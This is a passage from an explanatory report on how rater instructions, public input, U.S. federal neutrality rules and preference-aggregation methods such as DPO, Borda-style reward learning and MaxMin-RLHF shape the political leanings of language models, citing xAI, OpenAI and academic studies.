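Pooling feedback determines whose judgements count, but the developer still decides what those people are asked to judge. Raters employed by a company follow written instructions, which can favour one side of a dispute whatever the raters believe. Both xAI and OpenAI have given their raters rules about politics. xAI's rules were leaked, while OpenAI published part of its own and later asked about a thousand people how its models should behave.

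The earlier gun control example, in which 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives preferred answer A to answer B, shows how much an instruction can change ratings. Suppose the developer tells raters to mark down answers like A. Some raters follow the rule whatever they think of it, and the rest keep judging by their own taste. The table gives the share of judgements that favour A.

| Panel | Nobody applies the rule | Half apply it | 80% apply it |
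|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals only | 70% | 35% | 14% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Conservatives only | 30% | 15% | 6% |

If 80% of a balanced panel apply the rule, A wins only 10% of the time. Replacing every liberal with a conservative, without any rule, would lower A's win rate only to 30%. The rule also reduces the effect of the panel's politics, but doesn't make it negligible. The difference between the reward gaps learned from the all-liberal and all-conservative panels falls from 1.69 to 0.94.

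### What xAI told Grok's raters

xAI calls its raters "tutors". In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the internal documents that xAI used to train them. According to CBS News, these documents told raters to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but it should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

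Other second-hand accounts give more detail. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports that raters had to challenge the chatbot's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. A newsletter article, The Pratt Perspective's *Grok AI*, lists racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism among the "social phobias" that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. The approved answer on racism against white people was "a hard yes". Answers in favour of diversity could count as policy violations. One worker told Business Insider that they seemed to be training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT", a reference to Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again".

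Elon Musk has described the aim as correction, repeatedly accusing rival companies of letting political correctness corrupt their models and promising "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". After the psychologist Jordan Peterson objected to Grok's "woke" answers, Musk attributed them to its training on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reported.

That defence has some merit. Evenly divided judgements would leave an existing left lean in place, so moving a model to the centre takes judgements that tilt right. But the reported guidance gives raters a reason to mark down unsupported progressive claims and no matching reason to mark down unsupported conservative ones, so it could push the model past the centre. An instruction to flag unsupported political assumptions of any kind would also have reduced a left lean, if the model had one, without this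 risk.

The general rules sound even-handed, and most of the slant comes from the examples. Almost anyone could accept the rule that Grok should not pretend both sides have merit when they do not. But a rater applying it must know which disputes have only one reasonable side, and raters learn that from the examples.

### What the tests of Grok can and cannot isolate

The New York Times tested Grok in July 2025 and found that its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. The overall shift was in the direction xAI intended. How much the raters contributed is unclear from these results, because xAI was also rewriting Grok's system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

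Changing a chatbot's system prompt changes its answers immediately, without any training. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's system prompt in July 2025 so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. A model given that instruction may well move right on questions where the media lean left, even if its raters knew nothing about woke ideology. Grok's answers after the change included praise for Adolf Hitler, according to PolitiFact, which considers both Grok's training and the material it draws on likely causes.

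Grok had already changed in February, the month of the Business Insider report. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Grok had begun to block results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation, and that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. If he was right, one person could alter Grok's political answers for every user, which no individual rater could do.

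The training data may have changed as well. Musk asked users of X for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", though it is unclear whether xAI used them. The newsletter Musk Watch reports that he also promised to update Grok after it relied on Media Matters, a progressive watchdog he was suing.

Separating these influences would take two comparisons. xAI could measure the effect of the system prompt by running one version of Grok with the old prompt and the new one. To measure the effect of the guidance, it could have two similar groups of raters judge the same answers, one with the guidance and one without, then train a copy of the same model on each group's judgements and test both copies under the same prompt. Researchers could do this with an open model, and if they included both liberal and conservative raters, they could learn how many apply a rule they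 dislike.

### OpenAI's rule against favouring a side

In February 2023, after users complained of political bias in ChatGPT, OpenAI published the part of its raters' guidelines on political and controversial topics. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company said raters "should not favor any political group" and called any bias that still emerged a bug. Some of the guidance was broad, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI held weekly meetings with raters to answer questions and clarify the rules.

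Kopytoff (2023), in *'I can't answer that'*, reported that the guidelines listed abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights among "culture war" topics. They allowed ChatGPT to give a user an argument for using more fossil fuels. But if someone asked for an argument in favour of genocide or terrorist attacks, it should only describe the arguments that historical people and movements had made.

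That distinction rests on the same judgement that xAI asked of its raters, namely which disputes have two legitimate sides, though few people would quarrel with the distinction itself. Many liberals would object if OpenAI treated homosexuality as a matter of debate, and many religious conservatives would object if it treated the matter as settled. Even a rater who wants to favour nobody has to know which disputes the company considers open.

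Instructions can also reverse which of two replies raters prefer on a matter of plain fact. In May 2024, OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) said that OpenAI intended to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and raters who carry out RLHF. One rule was not to try to change anyone's mind. In OpenAI's example, the model has already mentioned the scientific consensus, and the user insists that the Earth is flat. OpenAI ranks a reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs above one that calls the claim a misconception that contradicts the evidence.

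A rater who put accuracy first would probably rank those replies the other way round. Rankings that follow the rule would help train a reward model to give higher scores to replies that drop the subject, and it might do the same when the subject is vaccines or election results. OpenAI recognised the difficulty and asked for comments on this rule in particular.

### Principles written by the public

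OpenAI had said in 2023 that the public should help set its models' defaults. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried something similar the same year. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

The experiment built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a list of written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles. A model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those verdicts serve as preference pairs. The principles largely replace the instructions that human raters would otherwise follow, so changing only the principles tests the effect of such rules more directly than Grok's history can.

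About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant proposals, and kept those with broad support across the two groups of opinion that emerged from the voting. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. It emphasised objectivity and impartiality more, and tended to describe good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour.

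Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes about characteristics such as age or disability. The two models had similar political leanings on OpinionQA.

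Different rules did change the model, but apparently not its politics, perhaps because of how the principles were selected. A principle that only one of the two groups supported was unlikely to be selected, so the statements most likely to move a model left or right were not used in training. The model that judged the answers also had its own leanings, which could affect how it applied a principle as general as being impartial. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can let the public do much of the drafting without making the model worse, but it is little evidence of what a partisan set of principles would do.

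### A thousand people and the Model Spec

OpenAI's larger effort came in August 2025. Its report, *Collective alignment* (2025), describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI describes the group as varied in age, gender, race, education and use of AI, but does not mention politics.

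Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four answers to each, and gave reasons. Three of the answers came from a model that OpenAI had asked to represent different opinions about the best reply, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Varying the answers in this way avoids part of the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified, which is that raters can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer they never see.

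To check whether these preferences matched the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking use it to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 Thinking applied the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect preferences that the model already shared with the participants. Running the same comparison without the Spec, or with different rules, would show how much the text contributed.

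An average can also hide a group that mostly disagrees. If 70% of participants agreed with the rankings 95% of the time and the other 30% agreed only 45% of the time, the average would still be 80%. Agreement within each political group would be far more informative about political bias.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted some, and a model proposed others, keeping those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned products and practical constraints. Proposals that touched the Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

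OpenAI adopted one proposal about political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the report, gives the wording before and after. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the new wording and includes a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example of what the model may write.

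The new wording clarifies the rule more than it changes the principle, but it matters for neutrality. A rater who disliked a candidate might have marked down any speech in the candidate's favour and believed the old rule supported this. The new wording makes that harder to justify.

OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals, according to the same summary. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of individualised persuasion at scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

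OpenAI had a reasonable basis for refusing to allow tailored political content. Participants judged single answers, and a letter that persuades one neighbour looks harmless, unlike a million such letters. The October Spec applies the restriction even when a user describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about his vote. The model gives him only relevant information and general arguments, because a campaigner could otherwise pose as the voter to get tailored material. Still, political content was one of the few areas where the public and OpenAI clearly disagreed, and OpenAI's view prevailed on the more consequential proposal.

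### Scoring answers with the public's criteria

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released more of this survey's data in *CoVal*. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that an answer should meet the criterion, a negative one that it should not, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

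These ratings contain information that a preference pair lacks. For an answer on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants on average wanted arguments for and against, evidence from real trials, and serious attention to the possibility that people would work less. They did not want any hint that poor people are lazy. But a criterion asking for a clear, one-sided stance also had a positive average rating, which conflicts with the request for arguments on both sides. A developer can read this list, dispute an item and remove it, whereas a reward model's preferences come without reasons.

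Combining the ratings raises the old problem of aggregation. In the full version of the data, each criterion that an answer meets adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to the answer's score, which the researchers then divide by the highest score possible for that prompt. The fourth root gives more weight to widely rated criteria, but not much more. Only its author rated a written-in criterion, so one person's 10 adds 10 × 1 = 10 points. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average adds 5 × 2 = 10 points. One enthusiastic participant can therefore count as much as 16 moderately favourable ones. Conversely, strong ratings on opposite sides cancel out, as the two parties' preferences did in the gun-control example.

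Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. They warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. One of the four criteria requires a neutral tone without personal opinions. Another requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would endorse the second criterion, but a traditionally religious parent would not regard an answer that met it as neutral, so rules written by the public can carry a viewpoint just as a company's can.

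The researchers checked the scores with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. For each prompt, they ranked the original participants' favourite answer and two rewrites of it. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. Both figures can be true because if 62 people in 100 prefer an answer, a score that favours it matches the group's ranking but not the preferences of the other 38. The scores therefore summarise the group's overall preference fairly well but only weakly predict what any one person prefers.

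### Who decides, and who can read the rules

The four sets of rules differ in who had a say and in how much outsiders can check.

| Rules | Who decided | Who else had a say | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's guidance for raters | xAI | Nobody outside the company, as far as is known | Reports based on leaked documents |
| OpenAI's early guidelines for raters | OpenAI | Raters, through weekly meetings | The part on political and controversial topics |
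| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | Survey participants and people who sent comments | The full text and the survey data |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers, who edited the public's proposals | About 1,000 Americans, who wrote and voted on principles | The public's principles |

OpenAI describes its process in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final version. The company also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. A user who finds a slanted answer can compare it with the published rule and argue that the model broke the rule or that the rule is wrong.

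Raters see more than the Spec, however. OpenAI says the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions and most details of training, and that its models do not yet follow it fully. Outsiders can't check whether the instructions for a particular batch of preference data matched OpenAI's published intentions.

xAI has been open about a different layer. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can look for a political instruction there. They can't do the same for the training. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* found that the company gives some information about the role of users' data in training without directly answering the question in Stanford's index. Guidance for raters deserves at least as much scrutiny as a system prompt, since its effects become part of the model and remain when the prompt changes.

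### The American federal rules on neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets conditions for the models the United States government buys. It responds to the concern that ideological biases or social agendas built into models can distort their output. The order does not govern the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

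Agencies may buy only language models developed under two principles, quoted by the law firm Akin Gump in *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

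The ban would seem to cover instructions to raters as well as system prompts, since both can encode a judgement on purpose. Read literally, it would apply equally to guidance that slants a model to the right or to the left. Yet the only dogma named in the principle is one that conservatives oppose, and a company that wanted federal contracts could easily infer that the government objects mainly to left-leaning guidance. The word "intentionally" also leaves a large gap, because a left lean that a reward model acquired from pretraining, or from a panel whose politics nobody had checked, would not breach the ban.

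The Office of Management and Budget then issued the procurement guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, and contractors face new contract clauses, according to Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI White House imposes transparency requirements*. The rules exempt some uses, such as a contractor's incidental use of a language model for administration. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order itself allows for technical limits and for exceptions for national security systems. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director acts to keep it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI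 principles*.

Companies seeking government contracts must measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, as the Washington Examiner reported in *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that OMB's guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

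Letting vendors evaluate their own models is a serious weakness, because a model's measured lean depends heavily on the test. An OpenAI spokesperson told Miller, a Fox News reporter, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias. That figure uses OpenAI's own definition of bias and covers ordinary use, in which most questions aren't about politics. A forced-choice questionnaire could find a marked lean in the same model. Unless agencies specify a common test, two vendors could both report neutral models after measuring different things.

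## One reward model for people who disagree

Raters who follow the same instructions will still sometimes disagree, and a developer who trains one model on all their judgements has to settle those disagreements. In ordinary preference tuning, the training calculation settles them. The resulting model can almost always choose an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred, or it can choose a compromise that most raters ranked below their favourite.

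### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If β is 0.1 and the reference model writes A and B equally often, tuning multiplies the odds of A by exp(4.05), or about 58. The tuned model writes A about 98% of the time, even though 40 of the raters preferred B.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preferences by several orders of magnitude, and attributes this to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty favours both variety and answers that are likely under the reference model, and a single weight, β, controls both effects. A developer who lowers β to give the raters more influence therefore also weakens the pressure for variety. The paper's remedy, Soft Preference Learning, weights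 the two effects separately.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a penalty that makes the model's answers match the proportions implied by the reward model. It recommends this only for questions with no single correct answer. The table shows how often a model trained with each method would ideally write A.

| Method | Reference model writes A and B equally often | Reference model writes B four times as often |
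|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 60% | 27% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 98% | 94% |
| Soft Preference Learning, weight 1 on variety and 0.1 on the reference model | 60% | 57% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 60% |

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that when several raters judge the same pair of responses, standard practice is to reduce a split vote to the majority's verdict before training. A 60/40 split then looks unanimous, and nothing in the data stops the gap between the two responses' rewards from growing. Training on the vote proportions avoids this, but the reward model can still represent disagreement only as a smaller gap.

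### What DPO did to minority views

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, observed the problem during training. They took survey questions on global issues and had GPT-3.5 turn the possible answers into short dialogues. They then built preference pairs, matching the preferred opinions to the proportions in one country's survey and drawing the rejected opinions at random. They tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B.

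The researchers then tracked the reward margin, which is the reward DPO implicitly gives the preferred answer minus the reward it gives the rejected one. The margin rose during training for pairs that expressed the most common opinion. For pairs that expressed the least common opinion, it was negative and kept falling, so the models increasingly favoured the answer the minority had rejected.

Part of this result is unavoidable. If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, any single reward gives them equal and opposite margins, so it cannot make both positive. A different training algorithm would not help unless it gave the model a way to distinguish the two raters' judgements.

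Yao and colleagues make the model state an opinion before it writes. When asked about the European Union's response to climate change, for example, it first produces a label such as "very bad job" and then an answer that expresses that opinion. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), trains the two steps with separate loss terms. One term moves the probabilities of the labels towards the proportions in the survey. The other applies DPO to the answers, given the label, so a critic's preference for a critical answer no longer contradicts a supporter's preference for a favourable one. With GDPO, margins rose for both majority and minority opinions.

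The table shows the distance between Pythia's opinion labels and each country's survey, where 0 is a perfect match. Both other methods started from supervised fine-tuning.

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The model started close to the population, but DPO moved it away while GDPO brought it closer. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 Large in all three countries. GDPO also came closest in a test on real film reviews, in which the model chose a star rating and then wrote a review to justify it.

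However, these distances measure only the opinion labels, not the answers that users read. GPT-4o judged that the answer contained the stated opinion in only 47% to 63% of cases with GDPO, which was still better than the 36% to 47% with DPO. A model can therefore produce opinion labels in the right proportions but often fail to express those opinions in its answers. GDPO also needs data in which opinions are explicit, and a separate model for each population.

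### When a compromise beats the majority's favourite

Pooling judgements favours the majority when there are only two answers, but may not when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that, when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

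Suppose 55 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the rewards a Bradley–Terry model would learn, with A's reward set to 0.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | +0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B gets the highest reward even though 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. If β is 0.1 and the reference model writes all three answers equally often, the tuned model writes B more than 99% of the time. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the general result. At the best fit, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the real one, and an answer can have a higher predicted average only if it has a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model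 that can assign any score to each answer.

B is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, and note the usual criticism that it rewards blandness. On a political question, the rule might favour an answer that both sides find tolerable.

The compromise depends on C, though, which is nobody's favourite. If raters never see C, the reward model puts A ahead of B by 0.20, and the tuned model writes A 88% of the time when it chooses between those two. If the developer draws both answers in every comparison from the same pool, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of the pool. The program that generates the candidates can therefore change the winner without any rater changing their mind. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the winner, and language models readily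 produce them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer still has to define which answers count as similar.

Reducing each comparison to a majority verdict changes the winner again. Answers are then ranked by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule, and A comes first because it beats both B and C by 55 to 45. Two developers could give the same 100 people the same answers to compare and train models that respond differently, because only one of them reduced the comparisons to majority verdicts before training.

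Raters can also exploit the Borda rule. If the 55 who like A best falsely report that they prefer C to B, the averages become 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that preference learning gives raters this incentive. Random dictatorship, the main example of a strategyproof method in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), removes it by following the favourite of one rater drawn at random. Here it would choose A 55% of the time and B 45%. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but it never chooses a compromise that is everyone's second choice.

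### What comparisons leave out

A preference pair records which answer a rater prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which spares most users a slight annoyance, but poorer students may lose their chance of affording college. The researchers proved that no method can always determine an answer's average benefit to users from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

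Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can be. They give each user a satisfaction between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that a user prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k × (satisfaction with x − satisfaction with y)))

The number k measures how reliably people choose the answer that satisfies them more, and is unrelated to β. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves.

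For example, let k be 5. Twenty users get satisfaction 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while the other 80 get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The 20 choose A 99% of the time, and the 80 choose B 62% of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half of the comparisons, and the reward model scores the two answers about equally, even though average satisfaction is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. If there are many answers like B, all tied with A, training cannot single out A, and average satisfaction can fall to about 40% of what was possible.

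The cause is the shape of the formula. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, but its choices are only somewhat more consistent. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on drift from the reference model, its distortion grows at least in proportion to k, with about twice the slope of this bound when k is large. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially. That last result relies on raters comparing a very different mix of answers from the one the reference model writes, and the researchers leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes are the same.

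An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the lower bound exactly. It skips the single score and trains the model so that no other permitted model would win more than half of the comparisons against it. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it mixes the three answers. But in the Borda example, without a limit on drift, it would always write A, because A beats each rival. A method can therefore guarantee good average satisfaction in the worst case and still always give the 45 raters the answer they rank last.

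Halpern and colleagues also report that, under some conditions, a reward model ranks one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. This can happen because real reward models must score all answers with one set of parameters, and the best overall fit can get individual pairs wrong.

More information from each rater would help show how strongly raters feel. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough, under certain assumptions, to work out what kinds of people the population contains. Developers usually collect far more than two from each rater, so recording which rater made each comparison could recover information they already pay for.

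### Putting the worst-off group first

Even a method that maximised average satisfaction could leave a small group with answers it hates. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, chose a different aim, which they take from egalitarian theories of social choice. Their method looks for the model that maximises

(average reward of the worst-off group) − β × (drift from the reference model)

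It first sorts raters into groups without knowing who they are. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. Then it tunes a single language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the model in that group's favour.

The table gives an invented example in which 80 majority raters and 20 minority raters score three answers from 0 to 10.

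| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average | Worst-off group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the majority's side | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Takes the minority's side | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |

Maximising the average selects the first answer, while max-min selects the balanced one, which gives each member of the majority two points less and each member of the minority five more. Max-min would make the same choice if the minority had only two members, even though 98 people would then lose a total of 196 points so that two could gain a total of ten. Whether that is fair depends on what the points stand for. It might be fair to annoy the majority slightly to spare the minority an insult, but not to give the minority a prose style they prefer.

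The method also has to compare satisfaction across groups. A Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero, so adding five to all of one group's rewards would not change that group's predicted choices, but it could change which group counts as worst off. The developer needs to set a common baseline, such as each group's reward for the untuned model's answers.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model must fall short for some groups, and that their lower bound on the shortfall rises as a group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In their test with users simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the two groups were the same size. Accuracy for the second group fell to 49% when the first was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when the first was ten times as large. Accuracy for the larger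 group stayed between 72% and 73% at all the unequal ratios.

They then tuned Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 judge how often the tuned model's answers beat the original's by each group's standards. Each cell gives the first group's win rate, then the second's.

| Pair of groups | Max-min | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
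| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min helped the second group by about 10 to 15 points compared with a single reward trained on ten-to-one data. But the max-min models seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and the gain there is only two to eight points. The test used 50 prompts, too few to take a two-point difference seriously.

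Unlike in the invented example, the majority apparently lost nothing, probably because the groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min produced reviews that were both positive and short. It is much harder to satisfy everyone when people disagree about whether abortion should be legal, so we can infer little from these results about what the majority would give up on political questions.

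A developer can also protect dissenters without sorting raters into groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Their data mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, without saying which was which. With one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the mixture, so the hidden disagreement was detectable. When each answer was scored near the bottom of its range, the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 13% of the time, compared with 25% under ordinary training. The same approach would mark down an answer that one political side loved and the other detested, but it would also let any group that objects strongly enough veto an answer.

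*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar priority to deciding whose judgements to collect. In its experiments with simulated people, an AI predicts most preferences, and the developer collects true labels mainly from a designated group and from the people whose preferences the AI predicts worst. Collecting 20% of the true labels recovered 75% to 86% of the average accuracy lost by using AI labels alone. Changing the weights shifted the gains between the average person, the worst-served people and the designated group.

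### When everyone must get the same behaviour

All these rules share a limit, which Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) illustrate in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* with two equally common kinds of user who prefer opposite answers. Each user gets satisfaction 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. A model without information about the user's kind averages 0.5 however it chooses, even at random, whereas a model with that information can average 1.

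They tested the difference with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in overlapping groups defined by features such as age, gender and expertise. One shared policy, trained by Nash learning, had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group it served worst, meaning that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have satisfied its members 28% more. A policy that considered people's groups reduced this to 1.08. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, better than the shared policy, because training for the whole population had raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups.

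Many systems, however, cannot or should not adapt to the user. A moderation model on a public forum either removes a comment or leaves it up, and everyone sees the result. A model that drafts a city's official reply to a petition can produce only one reply. Matching the population's proportions would be no fairer here. If 60% of people want a certain kind of comment removed, a moderator that removed 60 out of every 100 identical comments would treat the people who wrote them arbitrarily.

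Questions of fact also call for one answer. Brodkey and colleagues ran a parallel test in which an AI playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of them false. Choosing an answer at random had a worst-group distortion of 1.74, and the shared policy reduced it to 1.36. Adapting to each group still did best, at 1.07, but the personas differed in age, education and preferred style, so a model could suit them by changing the explanation without changing the facts.

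When a model must behave the same way for everyone, the Borda rule's preference for compromise is often an advantage, provided that the candidate answers include one both sides can accept. A max-min rule is easier to justify when the majority would lose little by it and a minority would otherwise suffer serious harm. If two groups want opposite things and care equally, no formula can produce a compromise, and the developer has to decide whose preference prevails. At present, the value of β, the mix of candidate answers or the way a split vote becomes a label can settle that question, and the people who lose out have little chance of noticing.

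## Learning a separate reward function for each rater

A developer who keeps rater-specific labels can train a model to predict each rater's judgements separately, then settle disagreements after training by choosing whose predicted judgements to use. This is more complicated than training one reward function for each group, such as liberals and conservatives, but a rater's group is a poor guide to how that person will judge a particular text, as the ratings of cable-news comments showed for party.

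### What demographic facts add

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model could learn to predict individual judgements from facts about the rater. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had given 147,297 labels to 21,632 texts. The raters had judged the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of conversations with a chatbot, and whether tweets were positive or negative. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the label a particular rater gave to a text. One version of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

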